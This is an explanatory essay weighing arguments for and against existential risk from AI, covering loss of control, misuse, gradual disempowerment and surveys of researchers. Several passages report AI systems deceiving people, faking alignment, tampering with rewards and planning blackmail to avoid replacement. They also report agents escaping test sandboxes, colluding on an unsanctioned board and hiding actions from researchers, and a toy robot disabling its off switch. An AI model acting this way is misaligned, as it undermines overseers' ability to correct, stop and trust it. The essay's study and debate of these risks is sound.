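- The stated goal has a loophole, and a capable agent finds it.
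- The agent learns a different goal that happened to fit the training examples. If the coin in a video game is always at the far right, an agent might learn to run right instead of learning to fetch the coin. Nobody would notice until the coin was somewhere else.
- The agent takes over the mechanism that issues its rewards and pays itself as much as possible. It then has a reason to stop anyone from undoing this.

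Some researchers, including Hinton, rely on instrumental convergence. They expect agents with many different goals to try to preserve themselves, because an agent that is shut down can't pursue its goal. Models that learn by imitating people could also pick up the human wish to stay alive.

An agent with a strong drive to survive would do best to stop depending on people and then prevent them from interfering. While still weaker than people, it would do better to hide its goals and behave well. Bengio and colleagues doubt that a bargain between people and such an agent would last. A predator that eats all its prey will starve, but an invasive species can wipe out a native species that fills the same niche, and companies are designing AI to do what people do.

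Bengio and colleagues cite a proof that the best strategy for maximising reward, where feasible, is to seize the reward mechanism and protect it. The argument has an important gap, because the proof does not show that training produces agents that care about reward. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many children as they can. Similarly, a model might keep behaving in ways that earned it rewards without having reward as a goal.

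Bengio and colleagues also give some weight to the fact that nobody has proved their scenarios impossible, which is a weak standard. They call the likelihood of catastrophe unknown and appeal to the precautionary principle that people should proceed cautiously when a possible harm is extreme and nobody can tell how likely it is.

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could help researchers or check the work of agents. For example, if an agent proposed running a command, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a guardrail would block the command if that chance was too high. A forecast can change what it predicts, as when an election forecast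 affects how people vote. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen in a world where the Scientist AI did not exist.

The proposal would remove the drive for self-preservation if a very capable system can work without goals. But Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, and it seems impossible to them to define right and wrong formally without listing every case. A company whose competitors sell agents may also not want a system that only answers questions.

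### Evidence from experiments

Bengio and colleagues cite several experiments from 2024 in which models deceived people as a step towards some goal, or pretended to be aligned with them. They also mention a company that caught one of its models trying and failing to tamper with its own rewards.

Hinton has since pointed to newer cases. In 2025 he described a test in which a model read emails revealing that an engineer was having an affair, learned that the engineer was about to replace it, and came up with a plan to blackmail him. His main example in 2026 was from July, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He noted that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had hidden their actions from researchers. He told *The Guardian* that people used to dismiss rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened"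 (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

The blackmail test shows that a model can think of such a plan and choose it, but not how often models would do this in ordinary use, since the researchers supplied both the threat and the compromising emails. The attack on Hugging Face is more worrying because nobody staged it and the victim was a real company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That fits Bengio's concern about reward better than Hinton's concern about survival, and it isn't evidence that the agents had any lasting goal beyond the test.

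Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. These cases are good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted and that agents can get around restrictions, but little evidence that a system could defeat all later attempts to stop it. No experiment could safely test that last step, so the lack of evidence for it is not very reassuring.

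### Misuse

Hinton considers misuse the more urgent problem. In the Nobel interview he said it would soon be relatively easy to design viruses like the Covid virus, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He thought it crazy for companies to release the weights of large models, because attackers can then retrain them for a new purpose. He also thought language models were probably the main reason phishing attacks had risen 1,200% the year before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was still warning about AI-made bioweapons in November 2026, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

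The argument depends on the assumptions that a few people want to kill on a huge scale, that they mostly lack the expertise, and that AI will supply it faster than defences improve. All of this could be true without threatening humanity's survival. A cyberattack that crippled a country's financial system would be a disaster, but the country could recover. Even a pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail among scattered populations around the world. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis that found a permanent collapse of civilisation possible but extremely unlikely.

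The argument that misuse could cause mass death is much stronger than the argument that it could cause extinction. But misuse could also lead to loss of control, for instance if someone deliberately gave a capable agent a destructive goal. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI system able to design bioweapons could do far more damage if it escaped control.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power although no AI system plots against them and each one does what its owner asks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

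1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of that work. Companies and countries that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others, until people can no longer reverse the process.

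In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for more than a century. People can therefore influence companies as both workers and customers, but they have money to spend mainly because they work. If AI replaced their labour, they would lose much of their influence in both roles.

Governments could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the government. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has to give their interests some weight. One that relied on taxing AI profits instead might still treat them well, but they would have less power to insist on it.

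"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) describes a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces, and a harsher one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. It argues that even the milder outcome would be an enormous loss of human potential. The paper suggests monitoring AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue, but predicts that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps because any country that adopted them alone would fall behind.

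Countries that live off oil offer some support for the third step. Several of their governments raise little tax from citizens and allow them little political power. But some of these governments also pay for generous public services, so a state that does not need its people's labour will not necessarily abandon them. The steady share of income going to labour supports the claim that economies have needed workers, but by the same measure AI had not yet begun to displace them.

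The last step is the weakest. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to change their minds, the means to replace the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that all of these safeguards would fail permanently in every country powerful enough to matter. They reply that competition would push all countries in the same direction, which is plausible, but countries have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous competition, as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

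Some researchers consider gradual disempowerment very likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, on top of the risk from other causes. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that a sudden disempowerment of humanity was unlikely and a slow catastrophe more plausible. By September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

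### The argument from uncertainty

Some researchers and campaigners argue that even a modest probability of any of these outcomes is reason enough to act. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a 5% chance of killing everyone as cause for "extreme alarm". In October 2026 Hinton said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Russell and colleagues made a similar argument in 2015 when they compared safety research to home insurance.

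The usual calculation multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives. A precaution that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would save 80 million lives on average, though it would actually save either everyone or no one.

Precautions can cost lives too. Suppose the precaution is to delay advanced AI for a year, and that AI would otherwise prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur annually. The delay would then cost 6 million lives. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the initial risk:

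| Risk of extinction without the delay | Expected lives saved by cutting it by a fifth | Lives lost to the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80 million | 6 million |
| 0.5% | 8 million | 6 million |
| 0.05% | 800,000 | 6 million |
| One in a million | 1,600 | 6 million |

On these assumptions, the delay is worth it if the risk is above about 0.4%. The threshold would be much lower if the calculation also included everyone who might live in the future. But then almost any extinction scenario, however improbable, could justify almost any sacrifice, and many people take that as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

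Critics object that the 5% estimate has no sound basis. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that Hinton's 10–20% was "not grounded on science". Huang has a financial interest because Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, but his objection is reasonable. There is no record of similar events from which to calculate a rate, and the survey experiment with college graduates shows how much such estimates can change with the form of the question. Hinton agrees that nobody knows how to make the estimate, but he also calls 1% silly, and it is hard to see how he can be confident of both.

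The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is only weak support for them. Hinton adjusts his figure to allow for his colleagues' views. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2023 survey of published researchers, many of whom had probably heard Hinton's warnings before they answered. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that 5% is alarming, but they also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "a bit like baseball cards".

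The lack of a sound estimate does not make the risk zero, however, and the calculation does not need an exact one. In the example, people who put the risk at 1% and at 20% should both support the delay. To reject the delay, a critic has to argue that the risk is below 0.4%, that the delay would hardly reduce it, or that the delay would lead to far more than 6 million deaths. Measures with smaller downsides are easier to justify. In September 2026 Hinton asked for independent evaluators to test AI models, which could be worthwhile even if the risk were far too low to justify a year's delay.

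## Reasons researchers give for doubting the risk

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that Yann LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Few doubters are as certain, and their objections differ. LeCun thinks machines will have no urge to take over unless someone gives them one. Others think that really dangerous machines are a long way off, or that people will keep control of machines however capable the machines become. Some object mainly to the attention the subject gets.

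### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people fear a takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. The two went together in our primate ancestors, for whom intelligence helped in gaining status and having offspring. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and animals got their goals from evolution. Machines never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with a drive for dominance. Orangutans are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Arthur Samuel made an earlier version of this argument in 1960, when he replied to Norbert Wiener that a machine has no will of its own.

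*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. Stuart Russell replied with a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If that chance is 1%, a robot that leaves the person alone delivers the coffee 99% of the time, while one that presses the button always delivers it. Pressing is therefore the best policy, however small the chance, even though nobody gave the robot fear, hatred or ambition.

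This refutes the claim that a machine will protect itself only if someone builds in an instinct to do so. It doesn't show that a real robot would press the button, because the robot in the model values only coffee and faces no penalty for pressing. Zador objected to the lack of a penalty, since people might retaliate. If pressing the button brought a 5% chance that someone stopped the robot, it would succeed only 95% of the time and would do better to leave the person alone. LeCun would change what the robot values. If harming a person counted as much against it as losing ten cups of coffee, it would never do so to get one.

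Both replies are incomplete. The threat of retaliation works only while people can carry it out, and a more capable robot might be able to stop them. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have no need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. LeCun's penalty would also have to cover shielding the switch, hiding it, and talking people out of using it.

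LeCun was confident that designers could manage the risk. He thought they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. He argued that they could also correct the objectives as problems appeared. If all else failed, he thought a second machine designed only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones with similar computing power.

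LeCun cited Facebook, his employer at the time, as an example of a company correcting a bad objective, because it had stopped maximising clicks when that turned out badly. Russell thought the example supported his own view, since a very capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, which made the mistake and then fixed it, but the dispute is over whether people would have time to fix such a mistake in a much more powerful machine. Bengio worried that they might not. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and that Russell was not.

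TurnTrout, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complains that nobody in the debate discussed how *probable* it is that seeking power is a machine's best policy, or that training would produce such behaviour. LeCun came closest when he argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. But an animal that forages alone gains little from dominating others, so instrumental convergence also predicts that it won't try. A machine that does its task better with more computers would gain from acquiring them.

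In 2019 LeCun also said that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that invents its own strategies in the real world, and that until someone did, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". That was reasonable at the time, but it is hard to maintain after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but in 2019 he was relying on designers not to be that careless, and OpenAI was one of the world's leading AI companies. If agents can break into another company while doing what they were asked, they also resemble Russell's coffee robot. However, the attack fell far short of a catastrophe, and LeCun regards such incidents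 as "totally preventable".

In a 2019 essay in *The New York Times*, Melanie Mitchell criticised the idea that a superintelligence could outwit humanity yet lack the common sense to see what people meant by their instructions. This is a good objection to stories in which the machine misunderstands a request, but it has the same weakness as the similar hope in Russell and Norvig's third edition, because a machine can understand a request without having the goal of carrying it out.

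### Safety objectives that the machine cannot ignore

LeCun has also proposed a way to build safe machines, in the 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" and in many talks since. A chatbot produces its answer a word at a time, and training only makes bad answers less likely. LeCun's machine would instead use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each possible action, and choose the plan with the lowest penalty. Some penalties would measure how far a plan fell short of completing the task, and others would be guardrails fixed by the designers. A kitchen robot carrying a knife, for example, would reject any plan that brought the blade close to a person, because the penalty would be enormous. Users can sometimes get past a chatbot's training with a clever prompt, but they could not get past this guardrail that way.

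This would be an improvement if the machine predicted outcomes and scored them accurately. A robot can easily measure how far a knife is from people if it knows where everyone is. Manipulation is much harder to measure, and the machine would probably need another neural network to score plans for it. A search through millions of plans would then tend to find the ones that this network wrongly scores as harmless.

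Bengio raised a related problem in 2019, after LeCun had suggested that a powerful AI system could set another's objectives, much as one network in an image generator evaluates the pictures that another produces. Bengio replied that such evaluating networks tend to be biased, and that training a generator against one that never changes doesn't work. Fixing a guardrail in place protects people from a machine that would otherwise remove it, but also makes any mistake by the designers permanent. LeCun therefore wants part of the objective to remain trainable, though people could then also train it badly.

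LeCun wants to replace chatbots with machines that plan how to achieve an objective, but Russell's argument applies most clearly to those machines. It is uncertain how well the argument applies to chatbots.

### Is dangerous AI far off?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, has argued for years that people overestimate AI by judging it as they would a person. In a 2017 essay, "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", he pointed out that someone who recognises a game of frisbee in a photo probably also knows whether a frisbee is edible, but a program that labels the photo correctly may not. Today's chatbots can answer that question, but success at one task is still a poor guide to a machine's other abilities, as Brooks warned.

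In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews his own forecasts. He correctly predicted in 2018 that the next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023, but admits he had no idea it would be language models. He expects the dexterity of humanoid robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

By November 2026, Brooks was crediting neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success". But in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026), he compares them to steam power, which transformed the world for about two centuries. Around 1900 it stopped being the best answer to new problems, and it was no use for aeroplanes or rockets. He thinks current methods may also reach their limits, and says that nobody knows when. That is a good reason to fund research on alternatives but little reason to feel safe, because steam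 had industrialised much of the world before it reached its limits.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022. He believes that neural networks need help from symbolic AI, which uses programs that follow explicit rules. At a World Science Festival event, he said that most recent progress had come from the ordinary code that engineers put around language models, and that scaling up the models alone was not working.

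Marcus (2026) applies the same argument to the Riemann hypothesis in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calling the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but no sign of AGI. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. It also relied on Lean and an existing library of more than two million lines of mathematics written in Lean. Few other fields have anything similar, and no program can certify a business plan. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which led to little else.

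The point about checking is strong, because a system that gets immediate feedback on whether each step is valid can keep trying after a huge number of failures. But the comparison with Deep Blue is unfair, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus's belief that current AI could not have found the proof alone is also hard to test, and OpenAI's results in October had needed much less guidance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists further results from ten days in November, including proofs that separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. A more awkward problem for existential risk is that hacking also gives quick, clear feedback, because an attack either gets in or fails. Marcus's argument would therefore lead us to expect rapid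 progress in one of the more dangerous areas.

LeCun has said much the same about language models as Marcus, but more bluntly. In February 2026 he suggested that superintelligence might not arrive in his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he calls language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensors. By October, though, he was making an exception for mathematics and software development, which is a large one because AI is itself software. In Park's (2026) report from Seoul, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he says that outside those two fields current AI merely reproduces what people already know.

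The doubters have been most clearly right about the physical world. *MIT Technology Review* reported in October that the most advanced robots can perform complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything else, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). One new model showed signs of combining skills when it came close to putting a sweet potato in an air fryer without any practice at that job.

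| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Language models can only repeat what people know | Overtaken in mathematics and software |
| Nobody can build agents that find their own strategies in the real world | Overtaken, at least on computers |
| Success in mathematics will not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check | Open |
| Larger language models alone will not produce AGI | Open, and hard to test because companies now add so much else |
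| Robots are far from matching people at ordinary physical work | Still true |
| Current methods will run out some day | Untestable without a date |

The lag in robotics matters more for some catastrophes than for others. Without capable robots, an AI system would need people to run its power stations, so it would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. It could still take control by paying or persuading people to do its physical work. If language models turn out to be a dead end, that would only postpone the problem. LeCun co-founded a company, AMI Labs, because he thinks a better method exists. Doubts about language models, like the answers to Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows, concern when capable machines will arrive rather than whether they will be safe.

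### AI as "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that could hold even if laboratory progress is very rapid. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, through institutions that people control, and that nobody should think of it as a separate species.

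"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt the factories around them, which took decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because users want evidence that a system is reliable and regulators often require it. A model that can pass a medical exam in 2026 may therefore not treat patients on its own for a long time.

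Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, not because their brains have improved since the Stone Age. An AI system could likewise be very capable but have little power if people limited what it could reach, monitored it and kept the means to stop it. They expect people to do this because careless systems are bad for business. They argue that a machine that interprets orders so literally that it would turn the world into paperclips would fail at much smaller jobs first, so nobody would give it more responsibility.

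This is probably the best reason for doubting step 4 of the basic argument, that the machines prevail. It assumes that people will hand over power slowly and that machines will get only the power they are given, but not that AI will stop improving or that machines will be nice. Competition could make the handover much faster, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the second assumption, because the agents were still being tested and took access that nobody had granted. But it was also an early failure of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and OpenAI has strong reasons to learn from it, though a system that behaved well until it had enough power would give no such warning.

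Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a mathematical version of the argument about speed. An agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. With probability *β*, its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* would work. The chance that a test succeeds is

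*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

Suppose that 1% of the hypotheses would work. An ordinary agent with *β* = 0.1 succeeds in about 11% of its tests and a brilliant one with *β* = 0.9 in about 90%, so the brilliant agent makes discoveries about eight times as fast. That ratio can never exceed nine, however rare good hypotheses become, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. If each test takes a month in a laboratory, even an agent with perfect judgement makes only one discovery a month. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

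The limit follows from assuming that intelligence only helps an agent choose what to test. But a clever scientist can also invent quicker tests, run many at once, or replace some with calculation. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, including hacking and much of AI research. The argument is therefore better at ruling out new superweapons within days than at ruling out a takeover of computer systems.

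### Are the probabilities worth anything?

In July 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor published another essay, arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to make such estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike partly from physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, and they think expressing a judgement as a percentage does not make it evidence.

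A good forecasting record is little help in judging someone's estimates of very unlikely events. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, none of which then happens. If 1% was right for all of them, there was a 37% chance of seeing none. If the true figure was 0.01%, there was a 99% chance. It would be hard to tell from the record that the forecaster's estimates were 100 times too high.

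Public figures' estimates also refer to different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20% beside Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Survey answers also vary with the wording of the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should set policy by multiplying one of these numbers by eight billion lives. But their argument counts equally against LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. Governments also have to make decisions about dangers with no track record, and they prepared for nuclear war without knowing how likely it was. The objection is a reason to prefer measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar. They want society to become more resilient, for instance through better cybersecurity,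 and oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would concentrate power.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Melanie Mitchell argue that the warnings do damage even if nobody acts on them, because politicians and journalists who spend their limited time on hypothetical superintelligence have less for biased software, exploited workers and surveillance. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), Gebru and Bender make the same complaint about the summer's incidents that they had made about the pause letter. They argue that the hacking was a failure of security, and that the phrase "rogue model" shifts the blame from a company to its product.

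The complaint about blame is fair, but a company can still be liable when its model behaves in ways nobody intended. People who fear loss of control often want companies to be liable too. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Gebru and Bender also wrote that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked.

In "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present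 harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another, but it is weaker evidence about governments. Someone answering a survey can worry about every risk at once, whereas parliaments and summits have limited time. Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. A proper test would have to track laws, budgets and enforcement over several years.

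Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, says in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a fine subject for science fiction but "very, very harmful" as the dominant public discussion, including for young people. He blames naive 25-year-olds in Silicon Valley, many of whom he says are not really engineers, although that description does not fit Hinton, Bengio or Russell.

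Researchers who doubt the risk disagree about who gains from the warnings. Marcus (2026) claims in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that investors put in billions more each time someone predicts doom. LeCun told Forlini that the warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Neither Marcus nor LeCun offers much evidence for his claim.

### Marcus's partial change of mind

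Marcus has changed his public position more than any other prominent doubter, though not by much. In 2023 he signed the pause letter but not the statement on extinction. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) quotes him asking why people who really believed in the risk were working on AI at all. In May 2025 he still considered extinction vanishingly unlikely, because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet.

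Two months later Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%", mostly because of Elon Musk, as he explains in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. Musk's company could not stop its chatbot, Grok, from praising Hitler, and Musk had said he would at least like to be alive to see how AI turned out, even if it turned out badly. Marcus now thought that a reckless person with enough money, political influence and robots might release something disastrous by accident. He had lost some confidence in the people in charge of AI, and LeCun's argument about brakes depends on that confidence. He still did not believe that machines would want to take over.

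By September 2026 Marcus was again arguing against predictions of extinction, this time by 2030. He accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually and that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely fear it. But he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how a hostile machine would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it, and he thinks those who try know very little about war. It is reasonable to ask for such an explanation, although anyone who could describe in detail how a far more intelligent opponent would win would be almost as clever as that opponent. His objection also concerns only extinction, and all his arguments about human resilience are consistent with a future in which billions of people survive but no longer decide anything.

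## Studies of why researchers disagree

LeCun, Marcus and other well-known doubters have explained their views in essays and interviews. Most AI researchers never do, so researchers studying the disagreement have to ask them. Vael Gates interviewed them at length and Severin Field gave them a questionnaire, while the Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed to argue with each other for months.

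### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Probably under 5% of the people Gates contacted agreed to take part, even though the interviews were paid. Gates thought sociable people with time to spare were more likely to agree. The participants' median age was about 30.

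Gates put two arguments to them, which correspond to steps 2 and 3 of the basic argument for loss of control. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money, a goal that is hard to express in mathematics. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them.

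The researchers were split on both. Of the 95 who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 58 said at some point that it wasn't. At least 18 people must therefore have said both, so many seem to have been forming an opinion as they spoke. Their most common objections were:

- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
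- People have alignment problems too.
- Companies will test their systems and catch faults before releasing them.
- Designers won't choose an objective that causes the problem.
- Alignment doesn't need to be perfect.

The interviewees mostly replied to the argument about shutdown by saying that designers would choose objectives that didn't create an incentive to resist shutdown, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. Most of these replies, like LeCun's comparison with car brakes, rely on the competence of the people building AI. The comparison with people doesn't rely on this, but it is weak because one badly behaved person usually has limited power, and the argument is about machines that might have much more. Another 17 interviewees said they were more worried about misuse.

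About three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that AGI would arrive eventually. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concludes that expecting AGI is more or less a prerequisite for being concerned about the risk. This makes sense, since someone who doesn't expect AGI has no reason to worry about the rest of the argument. Opinions on whether AGI will arrive may also be the most likely to have changed since 2022. Of the 30 people who said that AGI would never happen, nine gave a date for it during the same conversation.

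These counts are approximate. Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed frustrated, and one person did most of the sorting of answers into categories.

### Tools and agents

Field used Gates's interviews to write the questionnaire for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* With the help of the AI model Claude, Field extracted the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned them into nine statements for people to agree or disagree with. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. In total, 111 people replied.

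The table gives six of the statements. The last three columns show each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
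| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Since 77% agreed with one statement and 43% agreed with the other, that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The 77% is therefore not the share of researchers who were worried.

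Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think it won't have goals of its own, people can switch it off, and the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation to emerge and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these "two distinct worldviews", which is probably too strong. The links between the beliefs are mostly modest, so many respondents must hold some beliefs from each cluster.

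The averages in the table suggest that the sharpest disagreement is about step 4, whether the machines would prevail, rather than step 3. Safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than the others to expect drives for self-preservation, but they were much more doubtful that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. This finding is tentative because the survey included about ten safety researchers at most.

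*Why They Disagree*, which analyses debates on a podcast, traces differences over existential risk mainly to beliefs about cause and effect, specifically whether a complex system behaves as its makers designed it to or develops behaviour that nobody designed.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, compared with 33% for the alignment problem. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. The people who knew these terms least were the least worried, and Field suggests that doubt about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

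But the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried went looking for the research. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The safety researchers, who knew the terms and were worried, could have produced a good part of that alone, so a fairer test would leave them out.

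Field found that 15% of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. The term refers to methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only about 25 people knew it well, so the 15% is about four people.

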